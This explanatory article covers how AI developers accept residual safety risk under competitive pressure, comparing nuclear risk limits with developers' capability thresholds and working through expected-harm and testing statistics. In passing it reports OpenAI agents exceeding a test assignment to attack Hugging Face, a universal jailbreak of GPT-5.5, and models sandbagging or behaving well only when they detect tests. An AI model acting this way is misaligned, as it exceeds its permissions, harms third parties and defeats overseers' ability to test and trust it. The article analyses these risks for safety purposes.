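# Acceptance of residual safety risk under competitive pressure in AI development

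## What residual risk is and when it has to be accepted

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product or activity after safeguards are in place. Safety engineers use the term for scaffolding, aircraft and medical devices, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Safeguards on advanced AI systems fail some of the time, so anyone who trains, uses or releases one accepts some residual risk. The companies that build these systems mostly make that decision themselves, while competing for customers and investors. Their governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, are also competing with one another.

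### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose a building firm puts up work platforms ten metres above the street. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so the drop is a hazard. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A ten-metre fall often kills, so the severity is high. The likelihood depends on how long people work near the edge, how often one of them slips there, and whether someone who slips can grab hold of something.

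Suppose, with invented figures, that platforms without guardrails would lead to ten serious falls a year across all the firm's sites. Those ten falls are the inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards are added. The firm fits guardrails and the number drops to two, which is the residual risk. The remaining falls have ordinary causes. BCCSA's *Hazard Guide*, written for the Canadian construction trade, gives the example of a worker who leans too far over the rail.

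The firm could reduce the risk further with nets and harnesses, or by doing more of the work on the ground. ISO/IEC recommend that it estimate the risk, compare it with what is tolerable, reduce it if it is too high, and estimate again. But according to their guide, every product keeps some residual risk, so someone has to decide when to stop. If a manager with the authority to do so opens the platforms knowing that two people a year will probably fall, that is risk acceptance. The rule the manager applies, such as "no more than two falls a year", is the acceptance criterion. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they tie the tolerable level to the current values of society. A platform can therefore be safe in this sense even if people occasionally fall from it.

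The absolute risk of the platforms is two falls a year, whatever other firms do. Their marginal risk is the number of falls they add to those that would happen anyway, which depends on what customers would do if the firm closed. If they would all hire a competitor whose platforms also see two falls a year, the marginal risk is zero, although two people would still fall each year. If half the jobs would go undone instead, it is one fall a year. Unlike absolute risk, marginal risk can only be estimated by guessing how other people would behave. ISO/IEC let an assessor evaluate a risk by comparison with similar products, but that is a weaker idea, because a platform that is only as dangerous as another can still add to the number of falls.

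Managers also use the word "risk" more loosely than safety engineers do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. Losing a contract to a competitor would count under that definition, but the safety standard counts only harm. The two meanings are easy to confuse in a race, since a company that says it has weighed the risks may have considered the danger to its market share along with the danger to the public.

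AI offers an unusually clear example of inherent and residual risk. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and any paying subscriber can use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic restricts it to organisations it has vetted. The inherent risk is the same for both, but Fable has stronger safeguards to reduce it. Some risk remains because people can get past such safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on current models from seven companies.

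### The harms and the companies

The harms at issue in AI are much larger than a fall. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build these systems.

The biological worry is that a model could give someone with little training help that once required a specialist. For cyberattacks, testers have measured what models can do. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.5, made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the same attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. By November OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-6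 Cyber, that found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anyone who finds such flaws can repair or exploit them, and OpenAI limited the model to approved security customers.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. A limited version of this happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond their assignment during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

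Amodei is also alarmed that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. If models do more of the research, each generation arrives sooner, and people have less time to study one before the next replaces it. Very fast automated research is therefore dangerous mostly because it makes the other residual risks harder to estimate and leaves less time to improve safeguards.

None of these risks has a fixed size. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on the safeguards developers install, how they test them, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice, where the odds are set in advance.

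Frontier developers are the companies or state programmes that build the most capable general models. In the United States, NDTV counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among them, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead at the end of 2026. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai or Zhipu (GLM), and Tencent. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Developers in both countries release models quickly. In September 2026, NDTV reports, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models, and the large American developers launched or updated at least ten to twelve.

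### Five points at which someone accepts risk

Public argument tends to fix on the day a model comes out. By then its developer has usually accepted risk several times over.

A developer first accepts residual risk when it starts a training run, the long computation that turns data into a model. Developers can forecast roughly how capable the model will be, but they cannot test it for a particular dangerous ability before it exists. Developers can choose to delay a run, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it put off its next large run by at least six weeks.

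Next, the developer uses the finished or half-finished model inside the company to write code and run experiments, often with access to the company's systems. Ziosi and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about the rules for internal use than about the rules for release. Some researchers suspect that rules for internal use mostly don't exist. Automated AI research also happens during internal use, so a public launch hardly affects the risk of harm from it.

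Testing a model also requires accepting some risk. To measure the model's inherent risk, testers have to use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. This exposes people to the risk being measured. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began as a test. The testing therefore needs its own secure environment.

All of this happens before the public sees the model. A company that trains, uses and tests a model but never sells it has still accepted risk on other people's behalf at each of those three stages. A law that applies only at release would not cover any of them.

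Release is the decision that outsiders can see. A developer can give access to a few vetted customers, widen it in stages, or open the model to everybody through its own website. In April 2026, two companies facing much the same hazard chose differently. Anthropic kept an earlier version of Mythos from the public because of its abilities, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5, which was nearly as strong at cyberattacks, and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer stresses that nobody outside OpenAI had the power to stop the launch. A developer may set out its reasons for release in a safety case, a structured argument that the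 system is safe enough for a stated use. If the reasons turn out to be wrong, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still patch the safeguards or withdraw the service.

The developer loses that option when it publishes the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and build on the model, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes, and the developer cannot recall every copy. Users can also retrain the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that attackers can restore harmful abilities that developers had tried to remove, so the residual risk of an open-weight model may rise back towards its inherent risk.

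### What a deadline does and what a rival does

Two kinds of pressure affect these decisions in different ways. The first is a deadline, which makes it more expensive to learn about a risk before deciding whether to accept it. Suppose the building firm's inspector wants another week to check the guardrail joints, but the site has a crane on daily hire and a client who charges for lateness. The deadline doesn't change the condition of the joints, but it raises the cost of checking them, so a manager who would have waited in a quiet month may now accept a risk about which the firm knows less.

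For AI developers, much of the cost of delay is financial. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they can justify only with steadily better models. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and developers have to earn a profit on that spending. Delay also harms people. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, counts lost medical progress among the harms of going slowly.

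A rival seems to reduce the benefit of caution. If a competitor will sell an equally dangerous model next month, holding one's own back looks pointless, because the public will face the same hazard a few weeks later anyway. If the competitor is also more careless, or hostile, holding back can look harmful. This reasoning about marginal risk can push a company towards release even when no deadline is near. In his first essay, Amodei warns that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but also that declining to build the technology may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. President Trump has put the second point more bluntly: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

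The room this leaves for caution depends on how far ahead the leader is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian then asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

The American companies are nearly level, and first place can change within weeks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index. In Anthropic's own published results, Fable led on a programming test by 69.9% to 61.2%, but Carbon led on a test of office work by 53.9% to 51.4%.

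The gap between the United States and China is a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with publicly available closed models. As of 3 December 2026, a closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

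The two figures cover different periods and tests, and observers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July the AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicted that the lag would grow to as much as nine months, because American rules had cut Chinese access to rented chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy. All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the comparisons are accurate, an American company that paused for six weeks could lose its place among its American rivals and still be ahead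 of China's best public models. A year-long pause would erase the lead under any of the 2026 estimates if Chinese developers kept up their present speed.

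## Setting the limit on acceptable risk

A manager who is paying for a crane by the day may find three falls a year easier to accept than a manager with no job waiting to start. It therefore helps to choose the acceptance criterion before the pressure arrives. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, organisations choose their criteria at the planning stage, before identifying or analysing any risks, and later compare the results of the analysis with those criteria.

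An authority can set a limit on acceptable risk in four common ways. It can name a number, such as the highest yearly chance of death that one person may face. It can tell people to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. It can weigh expected harm against expected benefit. If nobody can calculate the risk, it can put the limit on something easier to measure. AI developers mostly use this last method, by setting limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards.

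### Limits in numbers

Nuclear power has unusually explicit numbers. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts risks into three bands. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable. Risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable, and inspectors stop asking for improvements. In between, a risk is tolerable if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of its guidance to inspectors, contains these limits:

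| What the limit measures | Upper limit, per year | Lower limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's chance of death, from all causes connected with the site | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One member of the public's chance of death, from all causes connected with the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any one person's chance of death from radiation in an accident, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
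| The chance of accidents at the site whose radiation kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The first three rows measure the danger to a single person, however many people share it, and only the last concerns the number of deaths. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* compares broadly acceptable risks to crossing the road or taking a train. Unacceptable risks are too high even for people in the most dangerous trades, such as offshore fishing.

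A numerical limit is appealing because it is the same for every operator and does not change when a schedule is tight. However, ONR's framework has no legal force of its own, and an old plant above an upper limit may keep running if its operator can show that no practicable improvement is available in the short term. ONR is stricter about temporary exceptions. An operator cannot justify a period of higher risk merely because it is short, and inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending it.

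A numerical risk limit is only as useful as the estimate compared with it, and a small change to that estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the edition now under revision, warns inspectors not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation so that it just meets a target.

The limits also rest on judgement. For people living near a site, ONR converted its limit of a one-in-a-million yearly risk into a radiation dose. It assumed that each sievert raises a person's chance of a fatal cancer by 5 percentage points, which gives 0.02 millisieverts a year. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a government taskforce, objected that the average person in Britain already receives more than a hundred times as much, nearly all of it from natural and medical sources. In its consultation, ONR (2026) proposed raising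 the figure to 0.1 millisieverts, citing typical doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured. If the risk per sievert is unchanged, that is a yearly risk of five in a million. According to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR plans to publish the final principles in December and to update the limits once a government panel has reported on which nuclear risks are tolerable.

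The taskforce wanted the government to define tolerable risk because the definition depends on how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. It argued that regulators had been defining it because ministers had not, a role that companies have taken on in AI.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A British operator still has duties after it meets a limit. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 obliges employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to ask what more it could do and why it should not do it. Under a 1949 court ruling, it may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

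The law does not define "grossly". ONR cites a former health and safety chief's suggestion that, for risks to workers, costs should exceed benefits by a factor of up to three before an operator can refuse a safety measure. For risks to the public, the suggested factor was about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is high. Suppose a filter would prevent harm worth £1 million and the public risk is high. Whatever its finances, the operator would have to install the filter at a cost of £9 million but could probably refuse at £20 million.

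Some of these rules would matter a lot in a race between AI developers. Lost profit counts as a cost, so a developer under an ALARP duty could include the revenue it would lose through a delay, but it would have to show that this loss was grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Risks outside the operator's own activities do not count, so a developer seemingly could not argue that a competitor's product is just as dangerous, as several AI developers allow themselves to do.

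ALARP is not enough as a sole criterion, because a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be unacceptable if no practicable measure reduces it much. ONR therefore keeps ALARP separate from the numerical limits, and operators have to consider both. Inspectors also rely heavily on "relevant good practice", meaning controls that have usually been sufficient in similar circumstances. ONR acknowledges that this helps less when a risk is new. The most capable AI models have little established practice to follow, so a developer could claim to have done everything practicable even if the whole industry's safeguards were poor.

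The taskforce made the opposite complaint about nuclear power, describing ALARP as a ratchet in which one plant's safety features become the minimum for the next, even if the extra benefit is negligible. It recommended that risks below the lower limit should normally count as ALARP. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government has since promised an independent expert panel on the tolerability framework.

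American regulators are going further by removing a similar principle from their radiation rules while keeping the dose limits. In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), Ho Nieh of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares having both to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Drivers, police and courts would disagree about what the second rule meant. His point about clarity is fair, but a speed limit alone gives drivers no reason to slow down in fog. Nieh says the reforms respond to an urgent demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres.

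### Risks to everyone at once

Limits on individual risk work reasonably well for a power station because only a limited number of people live near it. If 100,000 neighbours each face a one-in-a-million chance of death every year, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year, or one a decade. An AI system could endanger everybody. If it exposed 8 billion people to the same risk, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year. At the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's upper limit for the public, one in 10,000 a year, it would be 800,000.

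Setting a limit is also difficult because very different risks can have the same expected number of deaths. One technology might kill about 8,000 people every year in separate accidents around the world. Another might kill nobody in almost every year but have a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people at once. Each person's risk is the same under both, so a limit on individual risk would accept both or reject both. Yet people can count and reduce the deaths from the first, while the second could end humanity with no chance to learn from the mistake.

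Weighing expected harm against benefit does not distinguish the two technologies either. The method multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so if each technology saved 20,000 lives a year through better medicine, both would pass. One advantage of the method is that it includes deaths caused by the late arrival of a useful technology, which a limit on risk alone leaves out. The taskforce similarly wanted ministers deciding which risks are tolerable to consider the gas that Britain avoids burning by using nuclear power. But the people who bear a risk may receive little of the benefit, and a company that does the calculation is estimating the benefits of its own product. ONR accepts cost-benefit analysis as a supporting argument but does not let operators use it to justify an intolerable risk.

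Safety engineers try to deal with large accidents by plotting, for each number of deaths, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. A regulator draws a downward-sloping limit, so that bigger accidents have to be rarer, and the whole curve must stay below it.

ONR uses a staircase of this kind for radiation doses to people outside a site. At the upper limit, accidents that give someone a dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts may happen at most once in ten years. The limit is once in 100 years for doses ten times as large, and once in 1,000 years for doses 100 times as large. For deaths, ONR has only the single step at 100 or more. The upper limit for that step is once in 100,000 years, which goes back to a 1990 report on a proposed power station at Hinkley Point.

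The slope of the line shows how much worse a society considers one large accident than many small ones. If accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, the limit allows the same expected number of deaths from each size of accident. A steeper line penalises large accidents more heavily. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants, for example, has traditionally lowered the acceptable frequency a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths.

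If we extend even the gentler slope from ONR's upper limit for 100 deaths, an accident that killed 8 billion people could happen no more than once in 8 trillion years, which is hundreds of times the age of the universe. The imaginary technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would exceed that limit by a factor of 8 million. The curve therefore distinguishes the two technologies, but ONR did not design its figure for this purpose, and no test could show that a technology met such a limit. Physicists on the atomic bomb project had a similar difficulty with Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million for igniting the atmosphere.

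### Capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the probability of harm. They reason that a model that cannot help a novice build a biological weapon adds little to the danger of biological attack, however many people use it. Developers can test for an ability before release, but they cannot observe the yearly probability of an attack that has never happened.

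OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model has High cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. The framework defines the severe harm OpenAI wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it does not state what probability of such harm is too high.

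Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used similar thresholds. In the 2025 version, a model needed stronger safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic postponed choosing a threshold for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) found that the company dropped the category from version 3.0 in February 2026, although it continued to test for cyber abilities. Anthropic can still act on the test results, as it did when it restricted Mythos, but the policy did not specify in advance which results would require action. The company also publishes Risk Reports that explain why it considers its models' risks justified, which is closer to weighing harm against benefit.

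A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues judge this to be roughly the same danger that OpenAI's High level describes. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, so a model could reach it and still fall short of Google DeepMind's because the expected harm was too small. The two companies would then classify the same model differently, even though both had followed their own rules.

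### From inherent risk to acceptance at Google DeepMind

In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a threshold is one part of a longer process. Google first identifies ways its models could cause severe harm. The current list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from automated AI research and from models that undermine human control. For each route to harm, staff work out the minimum abilities a model would need, which Google calls critical capability levels. Google recently added lower "tracked" levels in some areas for harm that would be significant but not severe.

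Staff then assess the inherent risk by comparing the model's abilities with these levels. They give the model the tools and computing power that outside users might add, and set an alert threshold designed to warn them before the model reaches a critical level. If the alert goes off, they investigate and usually prepare safeguards. But if they conclude that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when the original alert was too sensitive, but a team with a launch date may be tempted to reach that conclusion anyway.

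A model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable with no further argument. If it reaches one, Google adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk by attacking the safeguards and running other tests. At a critical level, staff must also write a safety case. An internal governance body then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For misuse, the body can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have attempted such harm, and what rival models already offer.

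The final test is circular because Google accepts the model if safeguards have reduced the residual risk "to an acceptable level", without attaching a probability or number of deaths to that phrase. Google says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. This resembles ALARP, but British law favours safety by requiring an operator to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Google's framework has no such requirement. Two reasonable committees could apply the framework to the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

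The process also leaves gaps before release. For misuse, Google requires this judgement about safeguards only before it releases a model outside the company. For models that could speed up AI research or escape control, Google also requires it for high-risk internal use. Google can continue developing the model without the judgement in either case, although it separately requires adequate security for the weights.

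### Common rules for different developers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the 2025 text, signatories agree to describe and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They also agree to define measurable tiers for each risk, based at least partly on model capabilities and including one tier the model has not yet reached. They may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four the Code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

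Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. Judging the overall risk matters because a model could pass a separate test for each of four risks while the remaining risks were too high in total. Signatories must leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after testing, the tests have missed something, or someone gets round the safeguards. They may develop, release or use the model only if they have found its risks acceptable. This rule is broader than Google's own rule on misuse because it includes development. But the developer chooses the tiers, and the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster.

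In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to set minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks they start with expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average damage from a success:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

They calculate the expected harm with and without AI, subtract the second from the first, and add up the differences. In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $100 million. If a model increases the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model has added $80 million.

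The result then depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues assign a value of 1 to access through a public service, a lower value to restricted access, and potentially a higher one to open weights. The model in the example would add $8 million of harm a year if vetted access had a value of 0.1, and $160 million if open weights had a value of 2. A threshold based only on capability would not distinguish between these cases.

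To estimate an attack's chance of success, they break it into stages and multiply the probabilities of completing each one. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five stages succeeds about 33% of the time. Raising each stage to 90% increases that to 59%, so a modest improvement in a model's skill can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. They suggest testing this skill with the simulated 32-step corporate attack that GPT-5.5 completed in April.

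Their main estimate of the damage from existing cybercrime is $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They also use the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York law, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that increased worldwide cybercrime by 0.2% would add $1 billion in damage a year, which would be too small to detect given a confidence interval $900 billion wide. The laws count damage from a single incident, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how small an effect would matter.

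Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates, attack volumes and release values in their cyber model themselves, as illustrations, and do not claim that the model is ready to be used for release decisions. In biology, they found too little evidence to propose any numerical minimum. For automated AI research, they abandoned expected harm as a measure and proposed measuring the normal rate of AI progress, then checking whether a new model breaks the trend. This is easier to audit, but it would detect a speed-up only after progress had visibly accelerated, when the developer would already have been using the model.

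### The probability behind a threshold

Critics object that capability thresholds omit the most important number, the probability of disaster that a developer accepts. A developer that releases a model just below a threshold, or above it with safeguards, has accepted some chance of disaster, but the public cannot tell whether that chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would be a thousand times ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100. Two companies could publish the same threshold and accept very different risks. A company could also weaken its threshold under pressure without stating that it now accepts more risk.

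Defenders of capability thresholds reply that nobody can yet estimate the probability well enough to use it. The British limits came from industrial data, and engineers can observe how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and attackers change their methods in response to safeguards. A precise-looking figure might also encourage the same adjustments to the calculation that ONR warns its inspectors about. Where a hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself, which gives the defenders some support because a capability threshold does much the same.

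The defenders have a good case against basing a release decision only on a calculated probability, but a weaker one for publishing no limit at all. A company can choose how much risk to tolerate even if it measures that risk badly. For instance, it could announce that it will not accept more than a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and admit that its estimates run from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Outsiders would then know that the company cannot yet show that it meets its own limit.

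Anterola and colleagues take a workable compromise from earlier research. Developers would use risk estimates to set their capability thresholds, and use the thresholds for day-to-day decisions. The estimates could be rough, as long as people outside the company could see and dispute them. In biology, the range of estimates might be too wide to support any threshold. The developer would then have to defend a decision to go ahead without one.

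## Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place. For deliberate misuse of a model, the analyst can extend the expected-harm formula that Anterola and colleagues use by subtracting the added successes that the safeguards prevent. Finding believable figures for this calculation is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

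### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 capable criminal groups try to shut down a regional power grid each year. Without the model, 0.1% of attempts succeed, so the analyst expects 0.10 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. With the model and no safeguards, 0.5% succeed, so the analyst expects 0.50 a year, an increase of 0.40.

The developer then installs safeguards that refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. If the safeguards stop 90% of the added successes, 0.04 attacks a year still get through, for a total of 0.14. If they stop only 50%, 0.20 get through, for a total of 0.30.

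| Situation | Success per attempt | Expected attacks a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10% | 0.10 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 0.50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of added successes | 0.14% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Safeguards stop 50% of added successes | 0.30% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The safeguards don't reduce the original 0.10, because those attackers succeed without the model. The added risk is five times larger when safeguards block 50% of attacks instead of 90%, because the share of attacks that get through rises from 10% to 50%.

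If each successful attack does $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $140 million a year with the better safeguards and $300 million with the worse ones, compared with $100 million without the model. In most years there would be no damage. With the better safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.14 a year, so the chance of at least one in a given year is about 13%.

The number of attempts can change too. If the model encouraged another 100 equally capable groups to try, the total with the better safeguards would double to 0.28. The model's contribution would rise from 0.04 to 0.18, even though the safeguards worked as well as before.

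Evidence for these figures can come from experiments, incident records or expert judgement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists. Incident records rarely show whether AI helped an attacker. As criminals come to use AI routinely, analysts also lose the "without the model" figure and may have to estimate it by comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who do not.

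Since the inputs are uncertain, a careful analyst gives each one a range. A computer then draws a random value from each range, does the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results vary. If the best guesses for the number of attempts and the success rate could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the estimate of 0.14 could be anything from about 0.016 to 1.3.

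### What clean tests can prove

Suppose testers attack the safeguards *n* times and never get through. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If each attack has a chance *p* of getting through, and the attacks are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which that much luck would have only a 5% chance:

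(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

Thirty trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%, which would be enough to support the better safeguards in the power-grid example. Three hundred such trials lower the bound to 1%. Supporting a claim that safeguards fail no more than once in a million attacks takes about three million trials without a failure.

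The same rule applies to tests of what a model can do, and it is easy to forget when there are few runs. Anterola and colleagues list results for the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, completed the attack in none of ten runs, and they put its chance of success below 5%. Ten failures only support an upper bound of about 26%, and it would take about 59 failures without a success to get below 5%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

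Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add stronger safeguards when a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. In practice, a single completed run would be enough to trigger them. But a model that succeeds one time in four would fail all ten runs about 6% of the time, and would then be judged harmless. Under the proposal, developers would rightly fix the number of runs in advance. They would also fix the computing budget, because models got further in the attack when testers let them work for longer, with no sign of levelling off. A clean result at one budget is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do with a larger one.

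### Trials that are not independent

The 3/*n* rule works when trials are independent, as coin tosses are. Tests on AI models are not independent, because every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. Suppose testers send three million dangerous requests, all rewordings of 300 basic tricks. If all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively run 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of one in a million.

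The time and skill needed to find a jailbreak are probably a better guide to misuse than the percentage of requests that a filter blocks, because attackers learn. The AI Security Institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Anyone who learned the method could then have used it repeatedly, even though a count of failed attempts during the first five hours would have looked reassuring.

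The most troublesome failure of independence is evaluation awareness, the model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can produce any number of clean results. If it detects 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, only one trial in a hundred is informative. Three million clean trials then count as 30,000, and the bound rises to one in 10,000. If it detects every test, the trials give no bound on its behaviour elsewhere.

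A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The model may then be able to do more than the test shows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned systems, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

One way to estimate the remaining risk is to look at how a model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic argued in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed but thought several parts of the argument were weak. It was more confident because the model had already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. Such evidence is less artificial than a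 test, but it arrives only after the developer has accepted the risk of release. A few weeks without a major incident also provide very little evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years of use, or about whether a model is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm.

### Errors in the analysis itself

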